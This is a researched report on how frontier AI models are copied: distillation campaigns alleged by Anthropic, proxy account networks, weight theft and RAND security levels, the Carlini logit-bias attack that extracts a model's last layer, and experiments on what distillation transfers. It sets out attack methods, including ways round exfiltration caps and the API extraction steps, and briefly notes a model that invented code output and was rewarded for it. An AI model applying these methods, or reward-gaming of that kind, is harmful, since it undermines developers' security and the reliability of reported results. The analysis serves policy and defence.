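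Anthropic counts using Claude as a judge as distillation, and in February it accused DeepSeek of doing this. In September it said that Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, and the phone maker Xiaomi had done the same. A teacher model can also supply training tasks. Anthropic says that Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, and that Xiaomi had it rebuild the programming environments from earlier coding sessions.

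### Everyday practice

Most distillation is much smaller and less secretive than the campaigns in the headlines. The Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed show the practice has spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use. Companies have built software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the training material. In a February 2026 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such teams.

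Chinese policy encourages distillation to some extent. In January, eight government agencies published a package on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation for industrial uses, and Shanghai and Shenzhen have promoted techniques that save computing power. But Reuters found no government document that instructs companies to distil American models, The Straits Times reports. A company that wants a small model for a factory could just as well distil a large Chinese one.

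American companies also distil other developers' models, and Musk's admission about xAI suggests that some of this is unauthorised. But no American provider has published a count of a domestic rival's queries, so the published figures for Chinese developers don't show whether those developers distil more than American ones.

### Proxy services and resold conversations

According to Anthropic, Chinese developers get around its ban on sales to China through proxy services, or "transfer stations", which pass customers' requests through large numbers of accounts. The services open accounts with false identities and stolen payment details, and also use credentials stolen from real customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. SecureWorld reports that the advisory describes a grey market in which this access costs a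 fraction of the official price.

Some proxy services also save the conversations that pass through them, without telling the users, and sell the transcripts to AI developers. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, trained on conversations it had bought from such vendors. Rules that target fraudulent access may not cover these buyers, because a company that buys transcripts may never have opened a false account or sent Claude a request.

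Anthropic also alleges that MiniMax set up its own proxy service behind a shell company to harvest conversations. Anthropic's published reasons are that the service hides its link to MiniMax and offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's. The inference about motive is fairly weak, because a reseller whose customers want American models has a commercial reason to stock only those.

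### The campaigns Anthropic has reported

Anthropic has published far more figures than any other provider. It released them in 2026 in a February post, a June letter to two US senators and the September threat report. This section takes the letter's figures from eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026).

| Disclosed | Accused developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
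| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not stated |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not stated |
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not stated |
| June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| September | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
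| September | Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| September | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The September report also accuses SenseTime and MiniMax but gives no counts for them.

Exchange counts measure how heavily a company used Claude, but not how much its models gained, because an exchange isn't always a training example. Most of the traffic that Anthropic attributes to Z.ai over ten days in June was for cleaning up reasoning that Z.ai had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and work on model designs, which is closer to hiring a programmer than to distillation.

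The two Alibaba figures should not be added together, because both include the period from 1 May to 5 June. The June letter covers 45 days, at an average of about 640,000 exchanges a day, and the September figure covers 92 days, at about 1.6 million a day. If both totals are right and Anthropic counted the same way each time, between 122 million and 151 million exchanges took place in the eight weeks after 5 June, or 2.2 to 2.7 million a day. That is possible, since Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day, but traffic would have had to stay close to the peak for two months. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later attributed more of the spring traffic to Alibaba. It has not published a daily breakdown that would settle the matter.

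The letter mentions almost 25,000 accounts, while the September report describes two main pools, one of nearly 5,000 accounts and another whose size it does not give. These figures are compatible, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that they match.

Anthropic gives its most specific grounds for naming particular companies in its February post. It matched IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and the metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It compared MiniMax's activity with the company's public product plans, and detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

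This is good evidence if Anthropic describes it accurately, but Anthropic has published only its descriptions, not the underlying records. In its September report, Anthropic claims "high confidence" but gives fewer reasons. It also reports that some of the accounts Alibaba used carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An account on a shared proxy network does not identify the company behind a request, so Anthropic has to sort the traffic by other means, and a mistake could attribute millions of exchanges to the wrong company.

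Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. In the June letter, it asked Congress to penalise Chinese distillers and further restrict their access to advanced chips, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. This interest is a reason to have the records checked, though it doesn't make the claims false.

### Customers' requests sent on to Claude

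In its September report, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's replies as coming from their own models. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and DeepSeek relayed requests from selected users who reached its models through other companies' coding tools. NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches* puts DeepSeek's relayed exchanges at 12.1 million, but in Anthropic's report that number covers all the distillation traffic it attributes to DeepSeek. The report gives no separate figure for DeepSeek's relaying.

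Relaying customers' questions to Claude spares the distiller from having to invent realistic prompts. Customers bring real problems with odd details, and the distiller can keep both the question and Claude's answer. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved at least some of the relayed exchanges and extracted reasoning from them for training. The other exchanges may only have given customers better answers than Moonshot's Kimi model would have.

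According to Anthropic, Xiaomi instead answered customers with its own models, saved the sessions and later ran them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model partly to collect these sessions, because most of the traffic to Claude began as the trial was ending. The timing is also consistent with Xiaomi running an ordinary promotion and only afterwards deciding to use the data this way.

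In all three cases, users' private data reached an American company they had not chosen to deal with. According to Anthropic, the requests contained names, email addresses and company documents. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, submitted surveillance data about one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. A request through DeepSeek exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told its customers that it was relaying their requests, and thinks DeepSeek's customers were probably unaware.

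The Information reported that Chinese authorities had opened investigations into DeepSeek and Moonshot over routing sensitive queries to Claude, according to NDTV Profit. The investigations suggest that the authorities took at least this part of Anthropic's report seriously, though they don't confirm it.

### Other accusers

OpenAI's accusations concern DeepSeek and contain less detail. In its February 2026 letter to the House committee on China, OpenAI said it had seen evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", including by new and concealed methods. Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* quotes the letter. This cautious wording refers to attempts, which may or may not have succeeded. Anthropic mentions that Google also published a threat report on adversarial distillation earlier in 2026.

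The joint advisory of 8 September covers more providers. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Anthropic's disclosures name all of these companies except StepFun, and also name Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies rely partly on industry disclosures, so the overlap is weaker confirmation than two independent accounts would be. For example, their account of MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours matches the one Anthropic gave in February.

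Some details in the advisory are puzzling. According to SecureWorld, it says DeepSeek's campaign fed the training of V3 and R1, and it lists GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek targeted. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before any of those three existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1. The advisory also says Moonshot used Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's report, published the same month, says Moonshot sent the vast majority of its relayed requests to Claude Opus. The only attempt to distill Fable that Anthropic's report describes was by Z.ai, which targeted the model's hacking skills and gave up.

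The advisory's only claim about the Chinese government's role is that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the government could have known about the campaigns without directing them. SecureWorld adds that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction or coordination.

### How the accused have replied

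None of the six companies in the advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. Alibaba had not answered the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper reported on the June letter. The most specific denial from any of the companies is DeepSeek's statement in *Nature* about R1, which concerns OpenAI's models and came before Anthropic's accusations.

Most of the responses to the US allegations have come from the Chinese government. Its embassy in Washington called the distillation allegations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", in a statement quoted in CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the commerce ministry said the claims were groundless and lacked a legal basis. The ministry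 threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, made a similar argument about the June letter. He told Chen and Zhang (2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*) that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder", meaning that it wanted to stop others from rising the way it had. Anthropic accused SenseTime less than three months later.

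These replies mostly defend distillation as a technique, which the accusers also accept. They do not address the false accounts, the shared proxy networks or the dates and volumes Anthropic has published.

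## How weights are stolen, reconstructed or reused against their licence

A distiller works only from a model's answers. Someone who wants the weights can steal the file, calculate a small part of it from the answers, or use published weights in a way their licence forbids.

### Known leaks

The two best-known leaks happened without a break-in. LLaMA leaked in March 2023 after Meta had sent its weights to outside researchers. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and users noticed that it behaved like models from the French company Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as a quantised version of an old model, meaning that its weights were stored less precisely to save space.

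RAND cites reports on both leaks and counts at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In both cases the owner had given outsiders complete copies and relied on every recipient to keep them private.

No developer appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights since then. Few cases of malicious actors stealing weights are known, according to Alper's Reuters story *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The story reports that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI at the end of September 2026. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights. None of the companies immediately responded to Reuters.

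The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no thefts have happened. A thief copies the file, so nothing goes missing from the owner's servers. RAND's national security interviewees said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most advanced hacking groups stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them.

### Insiders, intruders and suppliers

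RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report and listed 38 ways to steal a developer's weights. An attacker can bribe or blackmail an employee, get an accomplice hired, or use ordinary hacking. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, which the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. An attacker can also go through a supplier, by robbing a contractor who has access or by tampering with equipment or code that the developer will install. Even a USB cable that sells for $180 can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

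A strong defence against one method of theft does not stop the others. Even if a developer guards its main servers perfectly, a thief can still take a copy of the weights that a researcher has left on a less secure machine. The experts broadly agreed that insiders were a serious risk, but disagreed much more about what the most capable states can do.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines a security level for each. A system at a given level can probably stop attackers in the corresponding class and all weaker ones.

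| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
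| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much priority the attacker gives an operation. SL4 should stop the kind of operation that leading state groups can each mount more than 100 times a year, while SL5 should also stop the few that a top state cares about most. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

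The higher levels are less well supported than the lower ones. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most and others considering that limit unnecessary or unworkable.

### Where developers stand in 2026

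Developers do not usually publish a score on RAND's scale. The only overall estimate comes from an undated talk, *Security*, in which Lisa Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. She stressed that the estimate was her own and that nobody had stated it publicly.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company has more than 100 new security controls and that 5.2 percent of its employees work in security or closely related jobs. An employee who wants access to the weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires. Anthropic's Level 3 is a different standard from RAND's SL3. It is meant to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that handle the weights.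 It excludes employees who have that access or can request it, and states that target Anthropic specifically. RAND's SL3 makes no such exception for insiders, so a company could meet Anthropic's standard and still fall short of RAND's.

The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* disputes whether the company meets even its own standard. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the weights sit in many data centres that those companies run. The essay argues that the standard should cover these companies as attackers, and that they are far more capable than an ordinary corporate spy. Anthropic requires its partners to apply equivalent controls, including limits on access and protection against insiders. This is a reasonable safeguard against theft by outsiders but a weaker one against theft by the data centre's owner, because the owner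 applies the controls.

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version extends protection to insider threats and names RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for the industry. But Anthropic says in the policy that it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own, and that the goals in the accompanying roadmap are "not hard commitments".

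According to the roadmap, Anthropic doubted in May 2026 that it could move its work onto isolated networks within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much extreme security would slow its staff down, though these lacked the physical protection such security would include, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It aims to finish most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a newsletter from multipliercg, reports that the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn RAND's top security level into a standard that companies could adopt. It adds that most of the frontier Chinese models known to multipliercg have open weights, so there is no secret file to steal.

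### Why developers cap outgoing traffic

Khanna warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click. The click might start the theft, but the file then has to travel, and its size gives the defender an advantage:

transfer time = (number of weights × bytes per weight) / transfer rate

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Copying it at 100 megabytes a second takes about 2.8 hours, so a thief could finish overnight. At 1 megabyte a second it takes about 11.6 days, which gives the security team more than a week to notice the sustained, unauthorised transfer.

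Developers can protect model weights by capping the rate at which data leaves the systems that hold them. Anthropic introduced a preliminary cap in 2025 and called it more experimental than its other controls. It hopes to make the cap low enough that a thief who had broken through most of the other defences would still struggle to finish copying the weights before someone noticed.

Whether a low cap is practical depends on how much data has to leave for legitimate reasons. A token of text is about four characters long, so a service that writes a million tokens a second sends out only about 4 megabytes a second. If a thief could hide the weights in that traffic and take up a tenth of it, stealing the terabyte would take 29 days. Images and video take up far more room, and so does sending a new model to a partner's data centre, which needs an exception to the cap. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly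 about caps. Some thought that a cap was extremely useful and hindered legitimate users little, while others thought that it was ineffective and would severely harm them.

A thief can also get round a cap. Quantising the weights to half a byte each loses some quality but halves the time to 5.8 days. Sending the original weights over ten connections at 1 megabyte a second each cuts the time from 11.6 days to about 28 hours, so the limit has to apply to the total and not just to each connection. A cap on network traffic also does not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

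Securing the weights also doesn't protect the developer's methods, which people can reveal in conversation. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's security levels to design know-how and identify 44 ways to steal it. The specialists they consulted rated the human routes, including casual talk and conference presentations, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

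### Reconstructing a layer from a model's answers

Model extraction requires no access to the owner's computers beyond an ordinary account. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) describes the best-known attack on commercial language models, which relies on a bottleneck at the end of the network.

Before it picks the next token, a language model has summed up the text so far in a list of numbers, g. The length of this list, d, is the model's hidden width, typically some thousands. The last layer, W, turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, of which there may be 100,000:

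z = W g

The model produces 100,000 scores from only a few thousand numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently. In a toy model with three tokens and a width of two, the last layer might set the first score to the first number in g, the second score to the second number, and the third score to their sum. If g is (2, 1), the scores are 2, 1 and 3. If g is (0, 4), they are 0, 4 and 4. Someone who sees only the scores will soon notice that the third is always the sum of the first two, and can conclude that the model computes them from two numbers.

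The same reasoning applies to a full-size model. The attacker sends many prompts and puts the scores for each into one column of a table, Q. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, then shows how many columns are independent. That number stops rising at d, however many prompts the attacker sends, which reveals the model's width.

The calculation also gives the attacker the last layer, W, up to a linear transformation, which means they get W A, where A is an unknown invertible d × d table. The attacker can't work out A from the scores alone, because a model with W A as its last layer and A⁻¹g as its internal list produces exactly the same scores. For example, doubling every number in W and halving every number in g leaves the scores unchanged.

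An API does not normally return all 100,000 scores. But OpenAI and Google let customers see the log-probabilities of a few likely tokens, and also let them add a bias to the score of any token they chose, for instance to discourage a word. Together these settings were enough. An attacker could add a large bias B to some unlikely token i, which pushed it into the visible list next to a reference token r, and then subtract the bias again:

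z_i − z_r = log p_i − log p_r − B

By working through the vocabulary in this way, the attacker gets every score relative to the reference token, which is all the calculation needs.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading commercial model, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries. OpenAI and Google have since blocked the attack or made it more expensive. For example, a provider can stop the logit bias a user sets from affecting the log-probabilities the user sees.

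This is far from copying a whole model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 10,000, the last layer has a billion weights, which would be 0.1 percent of a one-trillion-weight model. The earlier layers do nearly all the computation, and they are not linear, so the same algebra doesn't work on them. Tramèr and colleagues could recover an entire logistic regression from a few hundred queries in 2016 because that kind of model amounts to a last layer with no layers before it.

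Carlini and colleagues say that learning this layer seems to have "no immediate practical consequences". They present the attack as proof that precise information can leak from a deployed model, and leave open whether such attacks could ever threaten developers more than distillation does. The width is still useful to a competitor because it is a clue to the size and design of a model whose owner has published neither.

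### Breaking an open-weight licence

Some open-weight licences are much more restrictive than others. Meta's original LLaMA licence prohibited commercial use. Its later Llama licences allow it, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users must request separate permission. The MIT licence, which many developers use, lets people do almost anything with a model as long as they pass on the copyright notice.

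Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for its Kimi K2 model, grants the usual MIT rights to use, change and sell the software. Under Moonshot's modification, a company that uses the model in a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name in the product.

This condition was central to the dispute over Composer 2, which Cursor built on Kimi K2.5. Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* reports that less than a day after the launch, a developer found the text "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in one of the product's API responses. Cursor's reported revenue was above the $20 million threshold, and its interface called the model Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi. Moonshot raised concerns about a breach of the licence, but later confirmed that Cursor's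 use was authorised under a commercial arrangement.

It is therefore doubtful that Cursor broke the licence. A model's owner can give one customer different terms from those it offers the public, and Moonshot's statement suggests that it did so here, perhaps without the knowledge of the engineers who complained. Whether the arrangement excused Cursor from naming Kimi would depend on terms that the companies have not published.

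The case shows how much enforcement can depend on luck. Moonshot had no logs of what others did with the weights they downloaded, and people identified the model because Cursor had left a revealing name in its software. If Cursor had changed the name, identifying the model would have required a technical test of where the weights came from, or an admission from Cursor.

### How the routes compare

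| Route | What the copier gets | Cost to the copier | What could give it away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft or leak | The whole model | Almost nothing for someone who already has a copy; a major operation for an outsider facing strong security | Access logs or unusual traffic during the theft; perhaps nothing afterwards, if the thief uses the model privately |
| Extraction | The hidden width and a transformed copy of one layer | Under $20 for two small models; an estimated $2,000 or less for GPT-3.5 Turbo | Large numbers of odd queries in the provider's logs |
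| Licence breach | The whole model, but only one that its owner has published | The cost of running it, since the download is free | Traces left in the product, or a test of the weights' ancestry |

Theft is the only one of these routes that gives a copier a complete model its owner meant to keep private, but the copy loses value over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, a rival could match a stolen model 16 months after it was first trained, using a quarter of the computing power. A thief can learn from the weights some of the methods used to produce them, but a thief who wants to keep up has to learn the rest or steal a newer model.

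## How much capability distillation transfers

Informed people disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In the Reuters story that The Straits Times published in November 2026, a US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Reuters did not name any of the three or report measurements from either side.

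Public statements are similarly divided. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers lack computing power and have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and distilling American models. The Brookings Institution, cited by Just Security, says only that distillation may partly explain how they get near-frontier results with much less computing power. Lee Kai-fu, who runs the Chinese developer 01.AI, instead credited efficiency in Malay Mail's *China’s AI leap* (2025). He thought the gap in some core technologies had shrunk from between six and nine months to about three because companies such as DeepSeek had learned to use chips and algorithms more efficiently. Neither Anthropic, which wants tighter export controls, nor Lee, who sells Chinese AI, is neutral.

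On a capabilities index from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Most leading Chinese models have open weights, so seven months is also a rough estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind, although the index compares countries rather than open and closed models.

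Rankings can change much faster than that. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for model intelligence in July 2026 and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released better models.

Distillation should produce a lag of several months, since a copier has to wait for a model's release, collect its answers and train on them. Developers who read published research and work out the rest themselves should also lag by several months. The lag therefore can't settle the dispute. Experiments in which researchers distil a model and test the student model provide better evidence.

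### From copying style to copying reasoning

In the best-known early experiment, models trained on ChatGPT's output picked up its fluent, confident style without much of its knowledge. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned models with between 1.5 billion and 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of that output. Human raters thought the fine-tuned models' answers were competitive with ChatGPT's. But on tests of tasks that the training examples did not cover well, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. Alpaca's near-tie with an OpenAI model two months earlier also came from people comparing answers, so it may also have reflected style more than knowledge.

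Results improved a great deal once student models could learn from reasoning traces. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, most of them containing R1's reasoning. The Qwen model with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult American maths competition for school students. When DeepSeek trained the same base model by reinforcement learning alone, it solved 47 percent.

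Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model. They also had it think for longer before answering, and it beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition maths by up to 27 percent. A thousand examples are too few to teach a model mathematics, so the traces probably taught it to make better use of what it had learned in pre-training.

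### How much of the gain needs a teacher

*The Distillation Game* (2026) describes a small-scale version of what Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of doing. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, an open-weight model with about three billion weights, on traces from three commercial models. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

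| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing further | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The gain on school problems was very large. On competition problems, the traces added one to five points to the student's gain from bare answers.

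Even the large gain may owe less to the teacher than it seems. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama model by reinforcement learning, using an answer key but no text from any teacher. Its GSM8K score rose from 0.8 to 40.7 percent. The two papers used different training problems, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But a model that can improve that much without a teacher probably had much of the ability already, despite its low initial score.

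To find out what a well-equipped copier would do, Javaheri and colleagues compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same questions. The smallest student learned from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, and the others learned from one with 14 billion. Each score is an average over three maths tests. The last column is the difference between using both methods and using reinforcement learning alone.

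| Student | Untrained | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both | Added by distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% | 1.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% | 0.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% | 0.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% | 6.2 points |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% | 6.8 points |

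The combination worked best for all five students. The last column matters most for the dispute about China, because it shows how much a developer that can already do reinforcement learning gains by also distilling. That gain is tiny for the Qwen students and substantial for the other two. The Qwen students may have had less to learn because their teacher came from the same family.

Distillation helps here by giving reinforcement learning something to reward. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

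pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a student model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts. If it makes eight attempts in training, it has a 0.8 percent chance of getting at least one right, so reinforcement learning almost never has a success to reinforce. If distillation raises the success rate per attempt to 3 percent, that chance rises to about 22 percent. An ordinary accuracy test would show little improvement, because the student still fails nearly every time, but the student now succeeds often enough to learn from reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues found this pattern in their students. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy more than distillation did, while distillation did more to increase the chance of at least one success over many attempts.

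DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student did much better from distillation alone than from reinforcement learning alone, but Javaheri and colleagues found the reverse in seven of the eight models they compared. The strength of the teachers probably explains the disagreement. DeepSeek's teacher, R1, was far better than anything DeepSeek could get by training the smaller model without a teacher, while the 14-billion-weight teacher in the other study had learned from the same kind of practice as its students. If this explanation is right, distillation matters most to developers whose teacher is well beyond what they could build alone, and less to those a few months behind.

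A teacher can also help remove a bad habit, as it did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the exception among the eight models. This model tended to solve problems by writing Python code and then making up the code's output. Reinforcement learning rewarded the habit because it often gave the right answer. The teacher's traces contained no such code, and the student stopped producing it. The model reached 84.7 percent with distillation, compared with 79.3 percent with reinforcement learning.

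All these experiments are on maths, and Javaheri and colleagues could combine the two methods only for students with up to three billion weights. The models that Chinese developers sell are far larger, and the alleged campaigns mostly sought programming and agentic skills. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests tasks closer to these. Its student can consult a stronger model while practising long tasks, but must later work without advice. The full method achieved an average success rate of 59.8 percent over five domains. The rate was 52.1 percent when the student learned from its own successful attempts instead of those made with advice, so the advice added 7.7 points.

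How the student learned from the advice also mattered. Plain imitation of the advised answers gave 55.4 percent, while consulting the adviser during practice, without distilling afterwards, gave 47.5 percent. Two developers could therefore collect the same number of exchanges and benefit quite differently.

### Anthropic's unpublished results

In its September threat report, Anthropic claims, based on its own experiments, that distillation can deliver "significant uplift" in agentic work, coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns harvested. It also claims that distillation can improve a model's ability to help with dangerous tasks in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either. The report gives no scores and does not identify the student models or the number of exchanges.

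Anthropic described some of this research in a Risk Report a month earlier. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, the company fine-tuned base models on transcripts from real use of Claude. The company counts distillation as successful if it uses roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology. When Anthropic shortened the reasoning in the transcripts, the student models improved clearly less in coding and hacking, which implies that the original transcripts helped. The results for biology were mixed. The summary gives no scores either.

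The threshold of 10,000 transcripts is low compared with the alleged campaigns. The smallest one Anthropic reported in February involved 15 times that many exchanges, although a single agent transcript can contain many exchanges. The 10,000 figure is part of Anthropic's definition, not a finding about how many transcripts a copier needs.

The results are also hard to apply because they come from a base model. Base models have had no training as assistants, so almost any good examples improve them. Alibaba or Moonshot would be training a model that had already been through their own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so they might gain much less from Claude's answers.

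Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, doubts that better evidence will come from the parties themselves, because copiers are unlikely to reveal their methods and accusers are likely to exaggerate the danger (Raffel 2026, *Updates, August 2026*). Anthropic could answer the suspicion of exaggeration by publishing its scores.

### What limits the student

A student model needs enough capacity and knowledge to learn from its teacher's outputs. Gudibande and colleagues found that starting from a better base model helped more than adding imitation data. But in *Beyond Imitation* (2026), where students learned to match a teacher's probabilities, larger students benefited less.

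| Student's size in weights | Gain on olympiad problems | Gain on programming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 4.30 points | 3.66 points |
| 1.7 billion | 2.58 points | 2.44 points |
| 4 billion | 0.00 points | 1.83 points |
| 8 billion | −1.03 points | 0.61 points |

The 4-billion-weight student still had problems left to learn, since it started at only 48 percent on the olympiad test. Large models can still benefit from a teacher, as DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student benefited greatly from long traces. But we can't assume that a frontier-sized student would get the same gain as a tiny one.

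The choice of prompts also affects what transfers. In the 2023 experiments, students improved mainly on the kinds of task their examples covered. Anthropic claims that gains now spread across subjects. This is plausible for reasoning, because checking one's work or breaking a problem into parts is useful in many subjects. It is less plausible for facts, because a student cannot learn a drug's side effects from traces about debugging software.

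Distillation can fail to improve the student if the teacher is poor. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compared two teachers with eight billion weights each, one of them trained to reason. Both labelled the same 401 articles to train students with 0.6 billion weights. The reasoning teacher's student scored 75.1 for the quality of its summaries, while the other teacher's student scored 56.9, no better than an untrained model. The reasoning teacher was one of the Llama models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so the skill had transferred through two rounds of distillation.

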